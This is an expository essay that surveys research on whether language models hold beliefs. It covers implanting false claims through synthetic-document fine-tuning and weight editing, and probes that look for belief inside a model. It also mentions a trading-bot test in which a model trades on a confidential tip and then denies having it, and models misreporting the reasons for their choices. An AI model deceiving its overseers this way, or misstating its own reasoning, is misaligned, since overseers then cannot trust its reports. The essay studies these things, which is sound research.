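In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct to test whether a model's belief stayed consistent as the conversation continued. Suppose a model is asked to name one city in Australia from a list of Sydney, Perth, Hobart and Darwin, and it picks Perth. Later, though the conversation has given it no reason to change, its answers imply that it had picked Hobart. Because both answers are correct, the change can't be the correction of a mistake or the result of ignorance about Australian cities. The design also lets the researchers separate inconsistency from other errors, such as faulty reasoning or a bias towards certain options.

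Making models larger did not by itself improve their consistency on this test, but training them further on code and mathematical text did. One possible reason is that code and proofs have to stay consistent with earlier choices. A variable set to 7 stays 7 until something changes it, while a novel or discussion thread can contain contradictions. But the models trained on code and mathematics also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistency of belief and consistency on the surface do not necessarily go together. For example, a model might keep to its choice of Perth but wrongly conclude from it that it had chosen a city on the east coast. A test that counted only contradictions in the text would give that model a lower score, even though it had kept the same belief throughout.

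### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Questions about bridges and cities test whether a model's statements are consistent with each other. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's statements are also consistent with its decisions. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result. The patients came from a US health survey, and the games came from matches between leading language models. Each of the nine models tested received 16 prompts for every case.

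Three of the prompts asked how likely the unknown fact was, either as a number, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these asked whether to screen the patient, vote against the player or choose one version of the experiment for a follow-up study, depending on the task. The remaining 12 formed four groups of three, and the prompts within a group amount to the same choice for anyone who wants the best average result. In one group, the first prompt said to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent, another said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, and the third offered a bet that would gain 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point if not. If the possible gain is $r$ times the possible loss, or missing a case is $r$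 times as bad as acting unnecessarily, then acting is worthwhile once the probability reaches $1/(r+1)$. Smolin and Wilder set $r$ to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

They then supposed that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. This is the model's degree of belief. The probability that the model acts in decision $j$ depends on $z$ as follows:

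$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $a_j = 1$ means that the model acts, for instance by screening the patient. $\beta_j$ measures how sharply the model responds to $z$, and it is always positive, so a higher degree of belief makes action more likely. $\alpha_j$ shifts the value of $z$ above which the model is more likely to act than not. If $\alpha_j$ is 2.2 and $\beta_j$ is 2, the model screens about 10 per cent of the time at $z = 0.10$, half the time at $z = 0.25$ and 90 per cent of the time at $z = 0.50$. To keep $z$ on the same scale as ordinary probabilities, Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model's stated number varies randomly around $z$.

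They estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from one set of cases and made predictions on others. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers well and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of their variation. For less capable models, the connection between $z$ and the decisions was weak and noisy. The more capable the model, the closer it came to acting whenever $z$ was above some fixed level and never below it.

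A single hidden number for each case was enough, since Smolin and Wilder's predictions hardly improved when they allowed two, or when they replaced the straight line in the equation with more flexible curves. They also checked whether a model's decisions contained information that $z$ lacked. Suppose a model screens only one of two patients with the same $z$. If the screened patient is more often the sick one across many such pairs, the decisions do contain extra information. In highly capable models, the average amount of this information was small, below 5 per cent on Smolin and Wilder's scale.

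Inferring $z$ from 15 answers is laborious, so Smolin and Wilder also tried inferring it from the stated probability alone. They compared how far each method's ranking score rose above 0.5, the score expected by chance. If all the answers together gave a score of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.86, for example, the stated probability would have recovered 0.36 of the available 0.40, or 90 per cent. It recovered more than 90 per cent for the best models but was a much poorer guide for weak ones. Asking a model how likely something is, which is a form of assent test, therefore works well on capable models in these three domains. We know this only because Smolin and Wilder checked the stated probabilities against the models' decisions.

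As with separately learned claims, a model could answer consistently without a settled view about the patient, because every prompt contained the whole case and asked for reasoning before the answer. The model could read the profile 16 times, judge the risk in much the same way each time, and give answers that a single $z$ predicts. In that case $z$ would measure how strongly the profile suggests kidney disease to this model. A dispositionalist could still call this a belief, because the model responds to the profile in the same orderly way whatever the question. A representationalist would want to know whether anything in the model persisted from one answer to the next.

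Smolin and Wilder used only cases in which a model gave all 16 answers in the required format. This excluded almost no cases for most models, but it excluded 37 per cent of the Werewolf games for Llama 3.1 70B, so the results for that model rest on fewer and perhaps easier games.

### Saying 60 per cent and refusing the bet

Suppose a model says that a patient has a 60 per cent chance of kidney disease. It then declines a bet that would gain 2 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point if not. Accepting would gain

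$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.8$$

points on average. A commitment test that expects believers to accept favourable bets would say that the model doesn't have the belief it stated. Smolin and Wilder discuss a case like this, and on their method the verdict depends on what the model does with other bets. If it declines whenever $z$ is below 0.70 and accepts whenever $z$ is above that, its degree of belief still predicts its choices. It is only using a threshold that is much higher than the one-third that would bring it the most points. If it accepts some bets at a $z$ of 0.40 and declines others at 0.90 in no discernible pattern, $z$ predicts nothing about its betting.

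They estimated these thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, stayed closest to the thresholds the prompts implied, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. That may be ordinary caution, since the prompt didn't tell them to seek the most points on average, and many people would also decline a favourable bet. Refusing to screen the same patient would be harder to excuse if the prompt had said to screen anyone whose risk was at least 33.3 per cent, because the model would then have stated a probability, accepted a rule, and failed to apply the rule to that probability.

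Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities. This is a lenient standard, because the method estimates $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ separately for each decision. A model can make the wrong choice about every bet and still count as coherent if its errors are regular enough. A stricter version of the experiment uses the same two numbers for every form of the decision and includes the threshold $\tau_j$ that each prompt implies:

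$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\left[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau_j)\right]$$

Smolin and Wilder fitted this equation to two of the three forms and used it to predict the third, and did the same with the three domains. A model that treats bets differently from screening rules can no longer pass just by being consistent within each. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, even when the form and domain were both new, but became much less accurate for the weaker models. So the lenient reading, that the belief is orderly and only the decision rule is off, is needed mainly for weaker models.

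### Choices and stated reasons

A model's stated probabilities can be a good guide to its decisions even when its explanations of those decisions are not. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two software options, each rated low, medium or high on four qualities. For drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how reliably patients take the drug). The prompt stated the aim, which for drugs was the best outcome for a patient over five years. Neither option was better in every respect. After choosing, the model had to name the quality that mattered most.

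From each model's choices on 400 problems in a set, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight it gave to each quality. They multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options and added up the results. Suppose the weights are 2.0 for efficacy, 1.5 for safety, 0.8 for durability and 0.5 for adherence. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and on durability, two levels worse on safety, and the same on adherence. The total in favour of A is

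$$2.0 \times 1 + 1.5 \times (-2) + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = -0.2$$

so the prediction is a narrow preference for B. The main driver of that choice is safety, which contributes 3.0 in B's favour, even though the model gives more weight to efficacy in general.

Across four families of models, each tested with and without extended reasoning, this method predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems. Giving all four qualities the same weight was about 11 percentage points less accurate. But the quality that a model named as most important matched the estimated driver of its choices only 61.0 per cent of the time. This match rate ranged from 36.8 per cent for GPT-5-nano on software without extended reasoning to 85.2 per cent for GPT-5-mini on policy with it. Extended reasoning raised the rate for three of the four families in all three sets of problems. The rate fell for Ministral, where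 the comparison was between two differently trained versions of the model.

Some of the mismatches are unimportant. If safety contributes 3.0 to a choice and efficacy contributes 2.9, a model that names efficacy as its reason is hardly wrong. Freedman and Toni sorted the problems into quarters by the gap between the most influential quality and the next. The models named a quality other than the most influential one 42.0 per cent of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0 per cent in the quarter with the largest. The models also were not naming qualities at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never gave it as their reason.

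The remaining mismatches seem to be real errors. In 314 cases where the model's stated reason differed from the estimated driver of its choice, Freedman and Toni removed one quality or the other from the drug descriptions. Removing the estimated driver changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, and removing the stated reason changed it in 36.0 per cent. The estimate from past choices was therefore a better guide to what influenced the model's choices than its own explanation, although the stated reason often mattered too.

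Freedman and Toni describe the result as a weak, local form of "superficial belief", a term they take from Schwitzgebel. Because the prompt fixes the aim, the weights can be read as beliefs about what affects a patient over five years rather than as a preference for safe drugs. The study does not show that those beliefs have any effect outside such choices. A model that gave safety the most weight might not say, when asked, that safety matters more than efficacy for patients in general.

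None of this contradicts Smolin and Wilder. A claim about how likely a patient is to be ill concerns the patient, while a claim about which quality mattered most in a choice concerns the model itself. People can also be right about one and wrong about the other, as when a shopper correctly judges that a jacket will last but is mistaken about why they bought it. If a model's stated reason for choosing drug B is efficacy when safety determined the choice, the mismatch counts against the belief that efficacy was its reason, but not necessarily against its beliefs about the two drugs.

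### When a decision is one more piece of text

When a model only writes text, its decisions are also text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that the strongest evidence of deception in people comes from catching them in an act that contradicts what they have said. A chatbot can easily make two contradictory statements, but it is not obvious why either should count as expressing its true belief.

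The objection applies to every decision in Smolin and Wilder's study. They asked the model to imagine the final vote in a game of Werewolf, and no player left the game because of its answer. No patient went for a test, and the points in the bets were worth nothing. Bets can reveal whether people mean what they say, because insincere people stand to lose money. A model hiding its view of a patient could state a low probability and decline the bet without losing anything, and the two answers would be consistent.

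But the decisions still provide evidence that the stated probabilities alone do not. To follow an instruction to screen patients with at least a 20 per cent risk, a model has to combine its estimate of the patient's risk with a rule it has just been given. This is a case of what Stich called inferential integration. A written decision can thus show whether a claim is connected to anything else in the model, but not whether the model is sincere.

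Agents that act through tools offer a partial reply. They still produce text, but other programs carry out some of it as commands. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that coding agents have more opportunities to do things that contradict what they say. In its everyday example, a programmer explains a model's mistakes by saying that the model thinks the project uses one piece of software when it uses another. An agent with that false belief will run the wrong commands, whatever it says about the project. Similarly, an agent might tell a visitor that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra and then, when the visitor asks for a flight to see it, book one to Sydney. The booking would give us a reason to doubt that the agent believes what it said, and that reason wouldn't depend on what it says next.

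A model that acts through tools may still be role-playing. In one well-known test, a model is told to play a trading bot called Alpha, which receives a confidential tip and can trade on it against company policy. If it makes the trade, its boss asks whether it had inside information. If the model then denies having had the tip, its answer conflicts with its action. But both the trade and the denial may be part of playing Alpha.

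Interpreting an agent's actions, like applying Stalnaker's definition, also requires some idea of what the believer wants. We can usually guess what an animal is after, such as food or safety, but researchers disagree about what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. An agent that books a flight to Sydney may believe that Australia's parliament is there, or it may have been looking for the cheapest fare. Instructions can make the aim clearer, as they did when Freedman and Toni had models choose between drugs, and a tester can then vary details that shouldn't affect the choice. If the agent still books Sydney when a flight to Canberra costs less, it was not looking for the cheapest fare.

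## Changing one claim and seeing which others change

Changing what a model accepts can reveal whether one of its answers depends on another, just as changing the fares can reveal whether an agent is looking for the cheapest flight. If a model accepts a claim $q$ because it accepts $p$, then getting it to accept $p$ should lead it to accept $q$ too. Comparing the answers without changing anything can mislead, as it did with the famous and obscure bridges.

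Suppose researchers get a model to accept that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1922, ten years too early. Before and after the change, they ask many times whether anyone could have driven across it in 1925. The effect of the change is

$$\Pr(\text{model accepts } q \text{ after}) - \Pr(\text{model accepts } q \text{ before})$$

If the model said yes 4 per cent of the time before and 90 per cent after, the effect is 86 percentage points. If it had stored the two claims separately, the figure would have stayed near 4 per cent. The researchers should also ask about the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937. If the model now says that people drove across that bridge in 1925 too, it may only have learned to date bridges too early. They must also make sure their training text never mentioned driving across the Sydney bridge in 1925, or they will have taught $q$ directly.

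An implanted claim is one that researchers train, edit or prompt a model to accept. They usually choose a false claim, because the model's existing knowledge then can't explain why it accepts the claim's consequences.

### Three ways to implant a claim

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One of the claims tested was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) rather than the usual 350°F (177°C). For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including supporting evidence and some of its consequences.

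The simplest method is prompting, which does not change the model's weights. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote 20 passages to place before the conversation, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

The second method edits the weights directly. Slocum and colleagues used a technique called AlphaEdit, which treats a matrix of weights $W$ in one layer as a lookup table. When the model processes "the optimal temperature for cake baking", the layer receives a list of numbers $k$ and produces another list that leads to "350°F". The technique looks for a change $\Delta$ to the weights such that

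$$(W + \Delta)\,k = v_{\text{new}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta K_0 = 0$$

where $v_{\text{new}}$ leads to "450°F" and $K_0$ collects the inputs that the layer receives for a large body of other text, in this case 20,000 samples from Wikipedia. The second condition protects everything else the model knows. Because each edit changes a single association, the researchers split each description into one-sentence claims and edited them all in.

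The third method is fine-tuning on synthetic documents. A language model writes 40,000 documents that support the claim, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers, totaling about 20 million tokens. The researchers then train the model being tested to predict these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

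### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 claims into four grades according to how plausible the model was likely to find them.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 (they voted not to) |
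| Event after the training data ended | 5 | President Trump dropped the tariffs he announced in April 2025 within days |

The researchers put the cake claim in the egregious grade. In most tests, they used another language model to judge whether each answer better fitted the false version or the true one, and discarded answers that fitted neither clearly. The rates therefore count only the clear answers. If 48 answers out of 100 fit the false version, 12 fit the true one and 40 are unclear, the rate is 48 out of 60, or 80 per cent, even though the model used the false version in fewer than half of its answers.

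The rates also need to be compared with those of the original model. For events after its training data ended, the original model often favoured the false version even before the researchers implanted it, because they had chosen real events that were surprising. The original model also declined to answer half of the direct questions about these events, while the model trained on synthetic documents declined a fifth. The rates exclude these refusals.

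### From the oven to the maintenance budget

A direct question about oven temperature is an assent test. Slocum and colleagues added three kinds of request to see whether the model also used the claim.

| Request | Example | What a believer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | At what temperature should a cake bake? | Say 450°F |
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Set the cake programme to 450°F |
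| Causal implication | What temperature-related safety rules does a commercial bakery need? | Plan for hotter ovens |
| Rough estimate | How much do bakeries spend on maintaining equipment? | Allow for ovens that wear out sooner |

The budget estimate is the furthest from the original claim. Suppose a bakery has ten ovens that cost $12,000 each and last 12 years at 350°F. Replacing them costs an average of $10,000 a year. If baking at 450°F shortens their life to eight years, the average rises to $15,000. To reach the second figure, a model has to connect the baking temperature to how hot the ovens run, the ovens' heat to how long they last, and their lifespan to the budget. The claim about cakes entails none of these connections. A baker who believed it, but thought that commercial ovens could easily withstand the heat, would not change the budget. An unchanged estimate is therefore much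 weaker evidence against the belief than an oven programme set to 350°F.

A model can also mention a claim without relying on it. Another of the 24 claims was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked for an estimate of the tuition revenue from graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The prompted model cited the Fibonacci claim as a reason for growing interest in such programmes. It estimated that there were 23 programmes with 20 students each and that each student paid $50,000, for a total of $23 million. The edited model reached $23.4 million without mentioning the claim. The model trained on synthetic documents discussed the claim at length and reached $66 million, but a single answer can't show how much of that was due to the claim. A judge looking for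 signs of the claim would find them in the prompted model's answer, though little suggests that the claim changed its total.

Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the implanted claims across these requests, though it used egregious claims less in practical tasks. Editing the weights did not, and the edited model often picked up one part or consequence of a claim without the others.

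Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents, which separated assent from use more clearly than changing the method did. In one version, all 40,000 documents were rewordings of the same description. When asked directly, the model trained on them endorsed the claims about as often as one trained on varied documents, but it used the claims much less in tasks and estimates.

One explanation is that varied documents connect a claim with more of what the model already knows. Another is that the documents state more of the claim's consequences outright, since the descriptions they were based on included some. To decide between these explanations, a researcher could remove every document that mentions ovens wearing out, train the model on the rest, and then ask it about the budget.

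### Holding on under pressure

Slocum and colleagues next tested whether the model would defend the claims. They told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

The prompted model often abandoned its claims. After the warning about fine-tuning, it correctly said that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment. The model trained on synthetic documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48. In all these tests, it was less firm about the egregious claims but kept most claims of the other three grades. The edited model did poorly at keeping its claims throughout, and it gave the true result on the Kansas question.

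Refusing to back down isn't always a sign of belief, since Schwitzgebel's condition is that a claim should be stable unless new evidence counts against it. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent mainly argued that a four-point margin was too narrow to have had such immediate legal effects. That is a poor reason to doubt the result of a vote, and anyone who believed the result would have been right to resist the argument.

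The researchers then showed the trained models what appeared to be a web search result describing the truth. This better evidence substantially reduced acceptance of the implanted claims, as it should if the models believed them. But for most grades, a search result supporting the false claim led the original model to endorse it about as often as the true result led the trained models back to the truth. Both the original and trained models may have been deferring to whatever authoritative text was in front of them.

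More reasoning made little difference. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and let it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Its rare changes of position could reflect firm belief. They could also mean, as the researchers suggest, that training doesn't reward models for questioning what they already accept.

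A model might also only pretend to believe an implanted claim. To test this, the researchers told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It endorsed the claim at a high rate when asked directly, but much less when also told to scrutinize its beliefs. When the researchers described situations in which a wrong answer would do real harm, the pretending model gave up false answers about subtle claims and earlier events much more often than the model trained on synthetic documents did. This is the closest the study comes to testing sincerity, and it suggests that the trained model was not just pretending.

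When the researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, the training worked about as well as it had without the notice for all but the egregious claims. Few people would come to believe something from 40,000 articles that each carried such a notice. This difference from people wouldn't rule out belief for Hofweber and colleagues, who don't require a model to have acquired its beliefs for a reason.

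Slocum and colleagues conclude that synthetic documents "often (but not always)" implant genuine beliefs, and that prompting and editing do not. Their tests support this for plausible claims, in that the model treated those claims much like others it had learned. Among the models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, larger ones accepted the implanted claims at least as readily as smaller ones.

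### The inverse-cube law of gravity

After training on synthetic documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

The model would count as believing the law under an assent test based on the physics questions, and under a commitment test that only required it to use the law, but not under one that also required it to defend the law. Even two assent tests would give different results if the model had to state the law in one and judge whether a text that stated it was correct in the other.

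Schwitzgebel would probably treat this as an in-between case. Joe's stinginess excused his silence about his beer, but nothing similar excuses the model, because someone who believed the inverse-cube law would be expected to defend it when asked to criticize a text about gravity. A representationalist might say instead that the model has stored both laws and that the request determines which one it retrieves.

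The wording of the request may also affect the result. In their published version of this test for the Kansas claim, Slocum and colleagues told the model that the text came from a language model with some false beliefs and asked it to say exactly what was false, which implies that there is an error to find. The model trained on the Kansas claim did not name the result of the vote as the error, so such a request doesn't always make a model reject an implanted claim. A useful control would be to give the gravity model a text that states the correct law and ask for its errors in the same way. If the model rejected that law too, its criticism would show only that it tends to find fault when asked.

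The difference in firmness between the gravity and Kansas claims fits a wider pattern. Slocum and colleagues found that, on most tests, the probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted more than half of the variation in how firmly claims took hold. The original model's ratings of how plausible each claim was were less predictive. In *The Web of Belief*, Quine and Ullian argue that people give up a belief less readily the more their other beliefs depend on it. The inverse-square law supports a good deal of physics, which could explain why the model resists changing it. But the law also appears in many texts, so the resistance might come from repetition rather than from any connection with the model's other beliefs.

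To see what the false law would disturb, consider a planet of mass $m$ that moves in a circle of radius $r$ around a star of mass $M$ and takes a time $T$ to complete one orbit. Gravity has to supply the force that keeps it on the circle:

$$\frac{GMm}{r^3} = \frac{4\pi^2 m r}{T^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 r^4}{GM}$$

The length of the planet's year is then proportional to $r^2$. Under the real law, it is proportional to $r^{1.5}$. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so its year should last about 27 Earth years ($5.2^2$) under the false law and about 11.9 ($5.2^{1.5}$) under the real one, which matches what astronomers observe.

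A model that accepts the inverse-cube law and has the right figure for the length of Jupiter's year must therefore change that figure, assume that another force makes up the difference, or reject the law. A tester can't work out from the law alone which answer about Jupiter to expect from a believer. Slocum and colleagues raise the same question about the length of a year on Earth, and they wrote long descriptions partly to settle such questions in advance.

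### When it is unclear what should change

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this difficulty affects ordinary claims as well. Suppose a model learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both be Canadian or both come from somewhere else, so a tester has no correct answer to compare with the model's answer about Obama's nationality. Even a minor change can cause this problem. If a model learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it can't work out from that claim where the prime minister does live.

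Some claims only make others more or less likely. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but few people could say by how much, and experts might reasonably disagree. The right change also depends on what else the model believes, as it did for the baker's budget. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's background beliefs before calling its response irrational. This makes a commitment test longer, because to test one belief, the tester has to establish several others.

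Deciding which other claims should change is hardest for the claims that would test a method most severely. Hase and colleagues find it hard even to begin listing what would follow if the Moon were made of cheese. It is unclear, for example, whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and told everyone it was rock. A low score on such a claim may mean that the model didn't adopt it, or only that the tester and the model made different assumptions about the rest of the imaginary world.

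### An artificial world with known rules

Hase and colleagues avoided these difficulties by building an artificial world in which they could calculate what should change. They took people and places from Wikidata, a public database, and added rules linking some facts to others. For example, where a person studied made certain occupations more likely. They generated 204 million tokens of text from these facts and trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on it from scratch.

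The standard for the right answer was a calculation based on Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. If the text contains $n_i$ sentences saying that Arthur Green studied at school $i$, the probability that he studied there is

$$P(\text{school } i) = \frac{1 + n_i}{\sum_j (1 + n_j)}$$

The researchers treated a new claim as extra sentences, as many as 1,000 in one version. To get the probability that he is an architect, they averaged over the schools:

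$$P(\text{architect}) = \sum_i P(\text{architect} \mid \text{school } i)\, P(\text{school } i)$$

Suppose there are only two schools, A and B, and the text names A eight times and B never. The probability that Green studied at A is then 9/10. If 70 per cent of former students of A and 5 per cent of former students of B are architects, the probability that Green is an architect is $0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 0.05$, or about 0.64. Adding 1,000 sentences that name B lowers the probability that he studied at A to 9/1,010 and the probability that he is an architect to about 0.06. A rational reader of this text who is told that Green studied at B should therefore stop thinking that he is an architect.

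Hase and colleagues edited the model by briefly fine-tuning it on the new claim. Afterwards, the model always completed the sentence about the person's school with the new answer. But when a second fact about that person should also have changed, it gave the new answer only 1 per cent of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed.

The edits showed that the model had not derived one fact about a person from the other. An observer who only compared its answers about people's schools and occupations might have concluded that it had, because before the edits its answers about the second fact matched the calculation in 97 per cent of the same cases. The edits didn't even change the model's response to the same claim in another form. After an edit changed Grace Stone Coates's school to San Salvador University, the model completed the sentence about her school with the new answer but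 did not accept a statement that the sentence was true.

But the 1 per cent figure depends on how the artificial world works. The calculation derives a person's occupation entirely from their school and gives no separate weight to sentences that state the occupation. In ordinary life, someone who had often read that Coates was a film producer wouldn't conclude that she was a politician after learning that she went to a different university. The model also seems never to have learned what words such as "not" and "true" meant in this text, so its failure to accept that the edited sentence was true may be weak evidence about models that have learned them.

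### Why edits to single facts do not spread

When editing one claim doesn't change the claims that depend on it, Hase and colleagues see three possible explanations: the editing method is at fault, the model can't keep its beliefs consistent, or the model is reproducing its training text rather than trying to say what is true. They also doubt that ordinary training would teach a model to revise its beliefs, because the text it learns from never changes. Even if a model could revise its beliefs, there is no obvious reason why a few steps of training on the name of Beyoncé's latest album would trigger a revision.

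Slocum and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with training on synthetic documents in a larger Llama model. The model used many of the implanted claims after training on synthetic documents, but AlphaEdit failed to spread them. So at least part of the failure was due to the method, and it doesn't show that the model couldn't connect one claim with another. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

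Part of the problem is that AlphaEdit attaches the new information to the model's internal activity at a particular phrase. "The amendment passed by 52 to 48" is short enough to edit, but it doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the rest of the story. A longer version that mentions Kansas, abortion and 2022 makes the activity that the edit relies on less distinct. The condition $\Delta K_0 = 0$ may also contribute, because it protects the model's other knowledge from the edit, including knowledge that should change if the new claim is true.

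If editing one of a model's claims leaves related claims unchanged, that is poor evidence about what the model believed before the edit. A model might have connected Australia's capital with the seat of its parliament in the normal way, yet still name Canberra as the seat of parliament after an edit that made it name Sydney as the capital, because the edit changed only that one answer.

### What a probe can add

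When a model endorses a claim in one test and rejects it in another, it is tempting to look inside the model for the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that something inside a model should meet before we treat it as a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it should mostly be right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
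- **Coherence:** it should fit with the model's other beliefs, so that the model doesn't represent both a claim and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** it should help to guide what the model does.

Coherence and use require the same kinds of connection as a commitment test, but inside the model. Researchers can't apply accuracy directly to an implanted claim, because the claim is deliberately false. They can only check a probe on ordinary facts and then apply the probe to the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues did this by training a probe on 200 statements that put companies, artists, plants and other things into the right or wrong category.

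For most claims outside the egregious grade, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original as false, both after training on synthetic documents and after prompting. Yet the prompted model abandoned many of the same claims when told to doubt them. When the researchers put that instruction before the probe's questions too, the probe classified fewer implanted claims as true, and the decrease was larger for the prompted model. The probe's readings therefore depended on the context, as the model's answers did. If the probe classified the inverse-cube law as true during a physics problem and as false during a criticism, we still would not know which reading showed the model's belief.

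A stricter probe had the opposite problem. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and looked for any consistent difference between false and true statements. They found one for most of the implanted falsehoods, but not for any about events after the training data ended or for three of the five about earlier events. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how "normal" a statement looked, so it may have detected how the model learned the claims rather than whether it believed them.

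Mendozza and Søgaard applied the four criteria to several models and reached a more favourable verdict. Large models did well on accuracy. Uniformity depended on the probes' training data, and probes trained on diverse statements found a consistent direction for truth across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads, the small components that combine information from different words. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays in a system. Their evidence for use also relied on an intervention, in which they pushed a model's activity along the direction for truth. To test whether accepting one claim makes a model accept another, a researcher would have to change the first claim alone.

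Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all four criteria and still not be a belief. A barrister who doubts her client may argue throughout a trial as if he were innocent. Philosophers call her attitude acceptance, meaning that she treats a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not she believes it. Like belief, acceptance guides what people do, can cover many subjects and has to be fairly coherent. But acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should stay the same across contexts and change with the evidence. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to distinguish the two. They also point out that a probe trained to detect truth might instead be detecting what experts widely believe, since experts would also believe most of the true statements in its training data.

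They would still use probes, but would also test how a model's behavior changes with its circumstances. Some of the tests by Slocum and colleagues already do this. They raise the stakes by describing situations where a wrong answer would cause harm, and they change the evidence by supplying a search result. The model trained on synthetic documents kept many subtle claims when the stakes rose and gave up many claims when given contrary evidence, which looks more like belief than acceptance. The second result is weaker evidence of belief, though, because the model defers to any authoritative text.

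The same approach could help with gravity. A tester could have the model calculate a spacecraft's course, first as an exercise and then for a mission with a crew, without asking it to criticize anything. If it used the inverse-cube law only in the exercise, it would seem to accept the law just to solve problems. If it used the law both times but still rejected it when asked for criticism, it might have separate beliefs that different requests bring out. Friedman and Duede also mention this possibility but doubt that a probe could reveal it.

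A probe would be most useful if a model kept up the same lie in every answer and action, because its behaviour would then look exactly like an honest believer's. But researchers would have no candid answers from that model to check the probe against, so they would have to rely on the probe's record with other claims and other models.

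## Inferences that people make and models may not

A model that accepts an implanted claim but not its consequences has failed a test of belief only if people who believed the claim would accept those consequences. People make some inferences so easily that nobody would think to check them. For example, anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can then say who the first woman in space was. Language models have failed at inferences this simple, sometimes completely, so a tester can't assume that a model with one belief also has the others that normally accompany it in people.

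### From "A is B" to "B is A"

The Tereshkova example comes from *The Reversal Curse* by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. They presented another 30 facts in both orders, to teach the model that such facts can be reversed.

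The largest version of GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time when the training text had put the description first, but never when the text had put the name first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random wrong name from the same set. Smaller models did no better, and neither did a small model trained on more than ten times as much text.

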